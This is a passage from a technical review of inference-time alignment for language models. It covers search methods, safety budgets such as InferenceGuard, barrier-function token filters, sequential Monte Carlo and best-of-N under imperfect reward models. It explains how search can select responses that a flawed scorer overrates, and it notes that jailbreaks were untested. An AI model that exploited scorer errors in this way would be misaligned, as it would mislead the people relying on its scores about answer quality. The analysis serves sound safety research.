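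The lead over ordinary best-of-N was smaller when Eurus guided the search. For Llama, it was 0.99 points when UltraRM both guided the search and scored the results, and 0.25 when Eurus guided the search. The two reward models may measure different qualities, but part of the larger gain is probably specific to UltraRM's scoring.

Kanai and colleagues report that AISP improves reward by up to about 40 percent, which is its lead of 0.99 divided by the baseline score of 2.38. This percentage is meaningless because the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. If every score were 10 points higher, the same lead would be an improvement of about 8 percent.

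For a reward model trained in the usual way on pairs, the difference of 0.99 means a predicted 73 percent chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring response. AISP's advantage was smaller when the researchers used GPT-4 as an independent judge. For Llama with UltraRM on SHP, GPT-4 chose AISP's response in 51.3 percent of comparisons and best-of-N's in 42.0 percent, with the rest drawn, so AISP won 55 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. With 100 pairs in each of three trials, this lead is only about 1.7 times its standard error. But AISP was also ahead for the other five combinations of model and scorer on SHP, and the average over all six was 45.9 percent for AISP and 38.3 percent for best-of-N.

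On HH-RLHF, the two methods tied in GPT-4's evaluation, at 41.0 percent each. Their rewards were also close. For Llama with UltraRM, AISP scored −2.45, while best-of-N scored −2.62 without noise and −2.60 with it. Across this dataset, AISP's results ranged from 0.05 points below to 0.17 points above the better version of best-of-N in each case. These figures come from the revised experiments, after the researchers discovered and corrected a missing step in the public code they had followed to prepare the HH-RLHF prompts.

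AISP needs many rounds to outperform best-of-N, and in the early rounds it did worse with the same number of samples. After 16 rounds, or 512 responses, its lead on SHP was 0.35 points for Llama with UltraRM and 0.03 for Vicuna. After 32 rounds, those leads were 0.99 and 0.32.

Kanai and colleagues also tried Llama-3-8B on other tasks without changing the settings. On the HumanEval programming problems, AISP solved 41.4 percent and best-of-N 34.1 percent. When they allowed programs of up to 1,024 tokens and used Eurus as the scorer, the figures rose to 43.9 and 39.0 percent, a difference of eight problems. On GSM8K, AISP solved 67.5 percent and best-of-N 66.0 percent. Both methods used a reward model to choose the answer, without running the program or checking the arithmetic, so a better search could help only to the extent that the reward model scored correct answers higher.

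The settings depend heavily on the scorer. The best values of λ were between 0.3 and 0.7 for UltraRM but between 60 and 480 for Eurus, whose scores have a much wider spread. The researchers tuned AISP separately for each combination of model, scorer and dataset, using ten training prompts each time.

### Distance from the base model

A small divergence from the base model is a sign that its other abilities are intact, while a large one gives the search more room to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Kanai and colleagues estimated the divergence for several settings of AISP on 100 SHP prompts, using Llama-3-8B and UltraRM:

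| λ | α | KL divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 140.9 | −2.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.9999 | 90.6 | −2.13 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 19.3 | −2.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 18.9 | −2.75 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 2.98 | −3.37 |

The second row shows the settings used for the main SHP result with this model and scorer. Raising λ from 0.3 to 1 would have cut the divergence by almost four fifths with no loss of reward. The tuning could not find this setting because it was based only on reward and the largest λ tried for UltraRM was 0.7.

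For comparison, Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. This bound is about 5.9 for 1,024 samples, and doubling N adds only about 0.7.

The two figures measure different things. The bound for best-of-N covers the response it selects, while the estimates for AISP compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the average push, and leave out the final choice among 1,024 responses. Still, AISP's 90.6 is so far above best-of-N's 5.9 that AISP at its tuned setting very probably moves much further from the base model. Some of its advantage in reward may come from moving further, and a fairer test would compare the two methods at the same divergence.

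### Running time

Averaging the noise takes very little computation, and Kanai and colleagues measured running times 1 to 37 percent longer than those of best-of-N. But generating 1,024 responses per prompt takes a lot of computation with either method, and is about a hundred times as many as TMPC generates for a long answer.

The overhead would be much larger for someone with plenty of processors, because AISP, like TMPC, has to run its rounds one after another. A single user would have to wait for at least 32 responses to be generated in sequence.

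An operator with many prompts can offset this delay by processing them together. If the hardware can generate 128 responses at once, best-of-128 handles one prompt per pass, so 32 prompts take 32 passes. AISP can give each of the 32 prompts four responses per pass and run 32 rounds, which also takes 32 passes and about the same total time. In a test on 100 SHP prompts, this version of AISP achieved higher rewards than best-of-128 as long as each prompt had at least four responses per round. However, all 32 users have to wait until the last pass for an answer, whereas best-of-128 gives the first user an answer after one pass.

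## Constraints that must not be broken

The text planners described so far lack the explicit constraints that made MPC attractive to industry. TMPC and AISP maximise a single reward, so if a response should also be harmless, the reward model has to include harmlessness in that one score. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, notes that MPC with learned components can still strictly preserve its constraints, whereas control through a language model loses the formal guarantees of classical MPC. Several research groups have tried to recover some of those guarantees for text.

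### Penalties and limits

A soft constraint is a penalty in the score, so a high enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose a planner subtracts 5 points from every unsafe text. An unsafe text with a reward of 7 then scores 2, which is higher than a safe text with a reward of 1.5. Under a hard constraint, the planner would discard the unsafe text whatever its reward and choose the safe one.

Raising the penalty to 6 fixes this case, but an unsafe text with a reward of 8 would still win. A penalty larger than the range of possible rewards would work like a hard constraint as long as at least one candidate was safe, but reward models usually have no fixed maximum. In the KL-regularised optimum, a penalty of 5 multiplies an unsafe text's probability weight by exp(−5/λ), which is about 1/150 with λ = 1 and 0.29 with λ = 4, while a hard constraint multiplies it by zero.

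A hard constraint is easy to guarantee if a program can check it, as with a word limit. The system checks each finished response and returns one that passes, or returns nothing. It is difficult to find a good passing response without generating thousands of candidates, and to enforce rules that no program can check exactly, such as a ban on toxic language.

### Feasibility

An unfinished text is feasible if it still has at least one acceptable ending. Suppose a product description may have at most 50 words and must end with a 12-word legal notice. Once a planner has committed to 40 words without starting the notice, no acceptable ending exists, although none of those words broke a rule.

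*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) gives an example with a limit of five letters per word. A system that only blocks violations as they occur will accept the tokens "mortg" and "infl", because neither is too long yet. But natural continuations such as "mortgage" and "inflation" are too long, so the system has to break off or write something strange.

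A text planner can avoid such dead ends more easily than a refinery controller, at least in principle. If one of its rollouts reaches an acceptable end, the planner can commit to the first step of that rollout and save the rest. The saved text remains an acceptable ending, whereas a disturbance in a refinery can make a safe plan unsafe. The method fails if the rollouts stop early, as the six-step rollouts of Predictive-Decoding often do, because a fragment isn't enough to determine whether an acceptable ending exists. A planner that hasn't yet shown its text to the user can also discard it and send a refusal.

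### Estimating whether a text will meet its constraint

Writing every rollout to the end is expensive, so Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, estimate from the unfinished text whether it will satisfy a stated constraint. They put the constraint into words, for example "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill". A language model then computes how likely this statement would be as a continuation of the text so far. The estimate is

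R = log P(constraint | text so far) / (number of tokens in the constraint),

and the system looks for the text with the highest value of

log P(text so far | prompt) + w · R,

where w is a weight. The search resembles beam search. To keep k unfinished texts at each step, it takes the 2k most probable extensions, computes R for each, and keeps the k best by the combined score. If the required keyword is "snow", for instance, "summer" may be the more probable next word, but "winter" makes the statement about snow more likely and can win.

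The sum is motivated by Bayes' theorem, which says that a text's probability given a constraint is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability of the constraint given the text. But the chance that a model would write a sentence about a constraint only approximates the chance that the finished text will satisfy it. Tu and colleagues tested this approximation by giving models pairs of texts and checking whether the better one got the higher estimate. For keywords, most models ranked complete sentences accurately. The planner, however, has to compare unfinished sentences at every step. Accuracy dropped sharply for unfinished sentences that differed only in their last word, though many models still exceeded 60 percent, against 50 percent for guessing.

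Even so, the estimate improved the output in all three tasks they tried:

| Task and model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | With the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords included, Falcon-7B | 88.7% | 87.5% | 93.3% |
| Keywords included, Falcon-40B | 88.7% | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Long factual answers, Vicuna-13B | 21.1 | 22.2 | 26.3 |
| Long factual answers, Llama-2-13B | 47.9 | 49.2 | 50.3 |

For the factual answers, the constraint was the text of the retrieved documents, and the score measured how many of three known claims the answer supported. In the toxicity test, compared with ordinary sampling, the method lowered the probability of a toxic continuation from 21.5 to 12.5 percent for Falcon-7B and from 14.0 to 10.8 percent for Alpaca-7B, but it also made the continuations somewhat less varied.

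All of these are soft constraints, so some failures remain. If a sentence needs four keywords and each is independently missing 2.4 percent of the time, about 9 percent of sentences will lack at least one. A simple program could catch those sentences, but no such program exists for toxicity or factual accuracy.

The method took 4.8 seconds per keyword sentence, compared with 1.0 for greedy decoding and 1.5 for beam search. For a long factual answer, the times were 63, 10 and 22 seconds, respectively. Tu and colleagues suggested training the estimator to make it more accurate, but left this to later work. InferenceGuard, a 2025 system, trains an estimator of this kind and combines it with a strict limit on the total penalty a response can incur.

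### InferenceGuard's safety budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, start from a constrained Markov decision process. This is the same description of text generation as before, with a second score added. A task cost, which is the negative of the reward, arrives when the response is complete. A safety cost arrives with every token. In its usual form, the problem is to

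minimise the average task cost, subject to: average total safety cost ≤ d,

where d is a safety budget. (Later costs count slightly less, through a discount factor γ.)

A limit on the average safety cost can still allow very unsafe responses. If nine responses have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 100, the average is 10, so the system meets a budget of 10 even though one response in ten far exceeds it. Ji and colleagues therefore require responses to stay within the budget *almost surely*, meaning with probability one.

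To enforce the limit, they add the remaining budget z to the state, which so far consisted only of the prompt and the text. It starts at d and changes with each token according to

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − safety cost of token t) / γ.

With γ = 1, this is subtraction. If the budget is 10 and the text so far has used 7, a continuation that uses 2 is still allowed, but one that uses 4 is not. The task cost becomes infinite once z reaches zero. This removes the need for a separate constraint, because a planner that minimises the new cost will prefer any continuation with a finite cost to one that overspends the budget.

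The idea assumes that safety costs are never negative, so a response can't regain any of the budget it has used. But the cost model in the experiments produces negative scores, since the average cost reported for one unmodified model is −2.89. If such scores entered the budget unchanged, a long harmless passage could offset a later harmful one.

### What the theorem guarantees

Under the safety theorem, any policy (a rule for choosing the next token in every state) that solves the new problem with a *finite* average cost also solves the original problem and stays within the budget almost surely. If a policy had any chance of producing a response with infinite cost, its average cost would be infinite. A finite average therefore means that no response with positive probability exceeds the budget.

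For this result, Ji and colleagues assume that the model's hidden states determine the costs and the next state just as the text does, because they work with the hidden states instead of the text. To prove that an optimal policy exists, they replace the infinite cost with a large number n and assume that the resulting cost function is bounded and never negative. They also assume that a state can't cost noticeably more than the states right next to it, and that the probabilities of what comes next change only gradually with the state. They then let n grow without limit.

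The most important assumption is that the cost is finite, because this amounts to assuming that the budget can be met. If every possible answer to a prompt exceeded the budget, every policy would have infinite cost and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The theorem also describes an ideal policy that nobody can compute, and InferenceGuard runs a limited search instead.

With n = 100, a policy that breaks the limit in 1 percent of responses loses an average of one point, so it could still be optimal if breaking the limit raised its average reward by two points. Averaged this way, n is again only a soft constraint. InferenceGuard's search is less exposed to this problem because it ranks individual candidates instead of averaging over them. If n is larger than any task cost, a candidate within the budget always ranks above one outside it. The search can then select an unsafe text only if every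 candidate is unsafe or the system misclassifies some of them.

### The critic and the search

InferenceGuard writes a response in blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens in total. For each block, it does the following:

1. The language model samples 128 continuations of the texts kept so far.
2. The system scores them. A continuation that has used up its budget gets the penalty n.
3. If all of them fail, the system samples once more and blocks each token that appeared at the same position in a failed continuation.
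4. It keeps the best 32 and moves on to the next block.

After the second attempt, the search continues with whatever it has, so it can return an unsafe response where a system with a truly hard constraint would refuse.

A critic, a trained network of about 0.7 billion parameters, can help judge unfinished texts. It reads the language model's hidden states and the remaining budget. One output estimates the probability that any budget will be left at the end, and the other predicts the final task cost. If that probability is below 50 percent, the continuation gets the penalty n even if it hasn't yet exceeded the budget.

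Ji and colleagues trained it on five responses from the base model to each training prompt, so it predicts how a text would end if the base model finished it without guidance. This is probably too pessimistic for a planner that will continue to search, since a guided continuation can recover from a beginning that the base model would usually finish badly.

### Safety rates and rewards

The test prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions that often invite harmful answers. Ji and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. They counted a response as safe if its total cost stayed within a budget of 10. Methods in the "penalty" rows add 5 times the safety cost to the task cost, while those in the "budget" rows use the infinite-cost rule. Best-of-N used 200 samples, and both beam search and InferenceGuard used 128 beams.

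| Method | Alpaca: safe | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: safe | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-N, penalty | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best-of-N, budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, penalty | 50.2% | 6.58 | 87.4% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, budget | 58.9% | 8.29 | 97.4% | 10.31 |
| ARGS, cost model only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
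| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

Replacing the penalty with a budget improved both safety and reward in every comparison. The average costs help explain why. For Beaver with beam search, the penalty gave a lower average cost than the budget (−4.21 against −2.94), but more than four times as many of its responses exceeded the limit. Unlike a budget, a penalty keeps giving the planner credit for making responses safer after they are within the limit, which lowers reward and does nothing for the responses that exceed it.

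On Alpaca, InferenceGuard without its critic was safe 29 percentage points more often than beam search with the same budget rule. The main difference between the two is that InferenceGuard tries again with blocked tokens after a failure, which probably explains most of the gain. The critic added only three points. These improvements lowered the reward from 8.29 to 6.81, still above the unmodified model's 6.15.

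A safety rate means little without a measure of answer quality. With the cost model as its only guide, ARGS was safe more often than beam search on both models, but its answers were broken sentences that said almost nothing, and its reward was close to zero.

Despite the theorem and the phrase "almost surely" in the paper's title, about one response in eleven exceeded the budget on Alpaca, though none did on Beaver. If the evaluation covered all 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate on Beaver could still be about one in 1,100. InferenceGuard with its critic took 71 seconds per response on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver, compared with about one second for the unmodified models.

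Even a perfect result would be a guarantee about the cost model's scores, not about actual harm. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to train the critic, guide the search and grade the results. If it gives a low cost to dangerous instructions in polite language, the search can return them and the test will count them as safe. The experiments also don't cover jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the researchers leave open whether their guarantee would hold for them.

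### Blocking tokens with a barrier function

Control engineers also enforce limits with a safety filter, a separate component that checks each command before the machine carries it out. If a driver steers towards a wall, the filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the car away from it. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In this example, h could be the distance to the wall. The filter limits how quickly h may fall, and the limit tightens as h nears zero, so the car has to slow down as it approaches the wall.

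Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied this to text. In their experiment, Llama 3 8B writes the text and a sentiment classifier rates how positive it is. The function h(x) is the classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "negative" and "neutral". A token t may follow the text x only if

h(x with t added) ≥ (1 − α) · h(x),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.

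Suppose the current text has h = 0.8. The table gives the lowest score the filter would allow after one more token and after ten, if each token used up all the room it had:

| α | After one token | After ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 1, the filter is an ordinary blacklist that blocks only tokens that immediately make the text unsafe. At α = 0, no token may lower the score. In between, the filter also blocks tokens that would lower the score suddenly, even if the text would still be safe. This is meant to exclude words that give a text a dubious tone before it becomes unsafe. Miyaoka and Inoue report that their filter reached the goal with fewer interventions. This makes sense, because a text that stays away from the limit seldom needs correction.

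The guarantee follows from the condition because if h(x) is at least zero, so is (1 − α) · h(x), and so is the score of the next text. But this requires an allowed token at every step, which is the feasibility requirement again. In control theory, h counts as a barrier function only if a permitted action always exists, and nobody has shown this for a sentiment classifier. The published algorithm checks tokens from the most probable down until it has found a set number of allowed ones. If most tokens fail, it has to run the classifier many times, and if too few pass, it runs out of tokens to check. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that a permitted action exists under mild assumptions, but it models a language model as a system that changes continuously, whereas a real filter has to choose among separate tokens.

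The guarantee also depends on how accurate h is on unfinished text. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) point out in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* that the classifier learned from whole texts, so it may judge "It is a nice day." correctly but not "It is a". They also consider the one-token check too conservative, because it can reject a text that only looks bad at first, and describe an extension that looks several steps ahead. *RBCBF* treats a violation as the result of risk that builds up over the text, and combines barrier control with rollback, which removes tokens already generated.

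Even a filter that works as intended lets a text get arbitrarily close to the limit, as the α = 0.3 row shows, so a small error in h could put the text on the wrong side. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a requirement to keep the text at least a fixed margin from the limit. Their proof, like the previous one, concerns a continuous-time model, and they illustrate it in simulations on a small transformer. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions to the model's hidden states instead of its tokens.

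Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove that the filter makes the smallest possible change to the next-token probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, but this doesn't make it the smallest change to the whole text. In the earlier product description example, texts that start with A (probability 0.6) stay within the word limit 10 percent of the time, and texts that start with B (0.4) do so 90 percent of the time. Neither first step breaks the limit, so a filter that enforces it leaves both probabilities unchanged. It then has to force an abrupt ending on most texts that start with A. Among the texts that the model would have kept within the limit without a filter, 86 percent start with B.

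### Sampling only acceptable texts

Sequential Monte Carlo aims at that last distribution. It tries to sample from the model's own distribution restricted to acceptable texts:

π(y) ∝ P(y) · φ(y),

where φ(y) is 1 if the text y is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. Every unacceptable text gets probability zero, and the acceptable ones keep the same probabilities relative to each other. Sampling complete texts and discarding the unacceptable ones would do this exactly, but if only one text in a thousand is acceptable, it takes about a thousand attempts to get one.

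Sequential Monte Carlo discards texts earlier. It maintains a set of unfinished texts, called particles, and repeats these steps:

1. The language model extends each particle by a token or a word.
2. The system gives each particle a weight, which is zero if the particle has broken the constraint.
3. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, in proportion to the weights. Particles with high weights get copied, and those with zero weight disappear.

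Of ten particles for the product description, about six would start with A and four with B. On average, 0.6 of the A texts and 3.6 of the B texts stay within the limit. After the system refills the set to ten, about 86 percent of the particles start with B, which is the correct share.

The system may give an unfinished text a weight of zero only if every possible completion is unacceptable, as *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states. It can therefore reject a text that is already over the word limit, because adding words can't make it shorter, but not one that starts gloomily, because it may end happily. Miyaoka and Inoue's sentiment filter removes texts that start gloomily anyway, so it also excludes finished texts that would have met the requirement.

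Sequential Monte Carlo can still fail when every particle reaches a dead end. If each particle has a 10 percent chance of surviving, a run with ten particles loses all of them 35 percent of the time, while a run with fifty does so 0.5 percent of the time. The method also saves little computation if violations appear only near the end, as they often do with a word limit, because the system then discards texts that are nearly complete. Particles copied from one survivor all begin with the same words, so the final set may contain little variety.

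Beam search looks for the most probable text, which is often very short. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* gives an example that is only two tokens long, including the token that ends the text. Its probability was about eight in a million, so the model would almost never have written it. In sequential Monte Carlo, by contrast, using more particles brings the samples closer to what the model would write under the constraint.

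*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) reports that closer approximations to the restricted distribution went together with better performance on a series of difficult benchmark tasks. This evidence favours methods that account for the whole text over filters that enforce a rule one token at a time.

### Particles with foresight

Particles waste less computation if they avoid bad directions. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict which directions to avoid. They tested their method, TRI-TSMC, on a diffusion language model, which starts with fully masked text and fills it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right.

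The network learns a *twisting function*, which changes the probabilities of the next step in favour of promising states. The ideal twisting function for an unfinished text x is

ψ(x) = average of exp(r/α) over all the ways the model could finish x,

where r is the final reward and α is a positive number that plays the role of λ in the KL-regularised objective. With this function, all particles would have equal weights and the system would never have to discard one. For a hard constraint, the corresponding function would be the chance that the text ends acceptably, which is the number that gave B its 86 percent in the product description.

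Nobody can compute the ideal function for a real model, so TRI-TSMC approximates it in rounds. It generates 16 particles, trains the network to make the better ones more likely, and starts again with the improved network. A limit on the KL divergence keeps each round's target close to the current distribution, so that a few lucky particles don't dominate the training. These are the results on 15 prompts, with 48 complete texts per method in every row but the first:

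| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) | Grammar score | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 104.4 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Best-of-48 | 44.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| FK-Steering, no learned foresight | 36.7 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| TRI-TSMC | 29.8 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, here GPT-2. TRI-TSMC's lead over FK-Steering, an earlier particle method, suggests that learned foresight helps. The jump in the grammar score is weaker evidence, because TRI-TSMC's reward included that score, while FK-Steering's reward in this comparison used only perplexity. GPT-2 also supplied part of the reward, so the perplexity column measures what the search was optimising. The variety of words fell as perplexity improved.

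Grammaticality is a soft constraint here, since ungrammatical text gets a lower weight but never zero. TRI-TSMC's results therefore show that foresight makes particles more efficient at following a soft constraint. Its proofs do not extend to hard constraints because they assume that all weights are positive.

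## Errors in the scorer and what planning does with them

InferenceGuard's safety guarantee is only as reliable as its cost model, and every other planner depends on its scorer in a similar way. Planners use a scorer to estimate which unfinished texts will lead to good endings and to rank complete responses. An error in the estimates can make the planner permanently drop a promising beginning, and an error in the ranking can make it return a poor response even though it has found a better one. Predictive-Decoding relies mainly on the estimates and AISP on the ranking, while TMPC uses the same scorer for both.

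### Judging unfinished text

Ma and colleagues compared language models' scores for reasoning and action steps with human labels. On AlfWorld, a household simulator, people labelled each step from 0 (the agent will probably fail) to 1 (it will probably succeed), and GPT-3.5 rated the same steps. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, people marked each step as correct or incorrect, and the score was the probability that Llama-3-8B assigned to the solution so far. They then repeated the comparison with three further steps of foresight.

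| Task and model | Calibration error, no foresight | With foresight | Correlation, no foresight | With foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld, GPT-3.5 | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.291 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.417 | 0.376 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual success rate. If steps with a score of 0.8 turn out well 60 percent of the time, the gap is 0.2. Correlation measures whether better steps get higher scores, which matters more for planning because a planner has to choose between candidates. A model that overrated every candidate by 0.2 would be badly calibrated, but Predictive-Decoding would make the same choices, since its weights depend only on differences between scores.

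Looking ahead helped on AlfWorld, but on GSM8K it slightly improved the less important measure and worsened the more important one. The first wrong step in a GSM8K solution typically scored about as well as a correct step, and the mistake did not become easy to detect until a few steps later. But looking ahead also lowered the scores of correct steps a little, so some overlapped with the scores of doubtful steps.

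Even the improved correlation on AlfWorld, 0.291, is weak, because it means GPT-3.5's ratings account for less than 9 percent of the variation in the human labels. The correlation rose to 0.521 when the researchers used future steps from the real simulator instead of GPT-3.5's predictions. Much of the error therefore came from wrong predictions about the household, which can't happen in plain text generation, and the rest came from the scoring itself.

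### What a better scorer is worth

In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the model's own probability with Math-Shepherd, a reward model that checks mathematical solutions step by step. These are the results on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B:

| Method | FLOPs for generation (trillions) | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 5.6 | 70.4 |
| Voting weighted by reward | 44.5 | 82.8 |
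| Ranking complete answers by reward | 44.5 | 85.9 |
| Guided decoding | 276.2 | 86.5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 360.0 | 85.5 |
| Predictive-Decoding | 182.3 | 87.9 |
| Predictive-Decoding, larger budget | 360.5 | 89.9 |

Predictive-Decoding had reached 78.5 percent using 161 trillion FLOPs when it used the model's own probability as the score. Changing the scorer therefore added about nine points for slightly more computation, a larger gain than planning had added to the plain model. The change mattered even more for guided decoding, which scored 63.9 percent, below the plain model, when it relied on Llama-3's own confidence. Ma and colleagues attribute this low score to overconfidence.

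Ranking complete answers gained 15.5 points over one plain answer, most of the best planner's 19.5-point gain, with an eighth of the planner's computation. It also matched tree search. The argument for planning comes from a test on 189 of the problems, where ranking more samples eventually stopped helping but Predictive-Decoding kept improving with more computation.

Planning can also help when a score changes too late to guide the next step. A simple score tested on AlfWorld measured how closely the agent's observation matched its goal. This score stays the same until the agent has taken several correct actions. With this score, GPT-3.5 completed 7.5 percent of tasks without foresight and 13.4 percent with six steps of foresight.

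### Why scoring token by token goes wrong

Math-Shepherd was built to judge steps, but most reward models learn from pairs of complete responses. In the usual training method, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

and training adjusts the scores until they fit people's choices. Nothing in this procedure determines the score of half a sentence. A planner needs an estimate of the finished text's score, but the reward model rates an unfinished text as if it ended there.

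Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take, and the answer could begin with "The usual dose is 500 mg." or "That depends on your weight, and". The reward model will probably score the first higher because it is acceptable as a complete answer, while the second breaks off mid-sentence. But the second may be the start of the better answer. Guidance at every token repeats this mistake hundreds of times. Each odd choice also becomes part of the text, which gradually stops resembling the reward model's training data.

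The evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't rule out other causes. In the English translation test by Wang and colleagues, ARGS, which applies a whole-response reward model to each token, scored 64.0, while the unmodified model scored 84.4. About 32 percent of ARGS's text had no counterpart, up from 10 percent for the unmodified model. GenARM scored slightly lower than ARGS, at 61.2, even though its reward model was trained to score tokens. The mismatch between whole responses and tokens therefore can't explain every failure of token-level guidance.

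### How search selects the scorer's mistakes

Ranking finished responses has its own problem. Let the measured score of a response be

score = q + e,

where q is its true quality and e is the scorer's error. Choosing the highest score favours responses with high quality and also responses with a large positive error. The more responses there are to choose from, the larger the error in the winner tends to be. Over-optimisation begins when further search raises the score but true quality stalls or falls.

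The effect of scorer error depends on the kind of error. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 responses then has an average score of 2.2, and the highest of 1,000 averages 4.6. On average, half of each score is quality and half is error. Choosing from more responses therefore means the scorer overrates the winner by more, but the winner's real quality still rises from 1.1 to 2.3.

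Suppose the scorer is exactly right about 999 responses in 1,000. The remaining one is a poor response, perhaps a confident answer full of invented details, with a quality of −2 but a score of 10.

| Samples | Chance that the flawed response wins | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.1 |
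| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | −2.0 |

At 1,000 samples, the search produces responses slightly worse than a single sample, even though the score is more than twice what it was at 100 samples. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this problem, because the scorer would pick the better response in 99.8 percent of random pairs.

### The theory of best-of-N with an imperfect scorer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed this problem mathematically. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over responses from the base model. They also need to know how rare good responses are. Their *coverage* number C compares the base model with a better policy, meaning one that gives good responses more often:

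C = average of π*(y) / P(y) over responses y from the better policy,

where π* is the better policy and P the base model. If the base model answers correctly 10 percent of the time, and the better policy gives only those correct answers, C is 10.

Up to constant factors, the true reward of best-of-N falls short of the better policy's by at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²),

where R is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows, because a larger sample also gives the scorer's errors more chances to win.

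The second term arises because a response can win only if it is among the N samples, so best-of-N can make it at most N times as probable as the base model does. The average squared error among winners is therefore at most N · ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that. In the example with the flawed response, ε² is 0.144, so the limit for 1,000 samples is 12, while the actual average error is 7.6.

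With the best choice of N, the upper bound on best-of-N's shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these bounds are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does this badly in some cases. They also prove that it can match the best possible rate under a stricter condition, that no response is vastly more probable under the better policy than under the base model. The right N may differ from prompt to prompt, and an operator usually cannot know it.

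### KL penalties and pessimism

The standard precaution is to penalise KL divergence from the base model, with coefficient λ. A large enough λ limits over-optimisation, but the factor exp(score/λ) gives enormous weight to a badly overrated response. In the example, the flawed response has a probability of 93 percent at λ = 1. At λ = 4 its probability is only 1 percent, but the penalty is then so strong that ordinary responses hardly improve. No value of λ raises average quality above about 0.3.

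Huang and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence. Its optimum is

base probability × max(0, (score − c) / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and c is the cut-off that makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight now grows in a straight line with the score, so an extreme score has less influence. They call the method *InferenceTimePessimism*, because it is cautious about high scores on responses that the base model rarely produces. It first samples N responses to estimate c. Then it goes through the samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

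Drawing from this optimum also takes far fewer samples, roughly R/β compared with at least exp(R/β) for the KL version. With R/β = 10, that means about ten samples instead of at least 22,000. For a fixed β, taking more samples can't push quality below a guaranteed level.

The researchers tested the method on three sets of questions with checkable answers. These are the percentage changes in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K:

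| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, searching over thousands of samples gave worse answers than not searching. With the two strongest, best-of-N was still far better than the plain model, and pessimism offered no advantage. Many of the differences on the other two sets were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers picked its best β but kept N fixed at 8,192.

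Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that earlier theory was too pessimistic about how well best-of-N performs. Multiplying all scores by 10 changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-N picks. People also usually supply only comparisons, so it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists. The paper therefore measures success by the *win rate*, the chance that the selected response is better than a fresh one from the base model, and measures the scorer's error by how often it misjudges such pairs.

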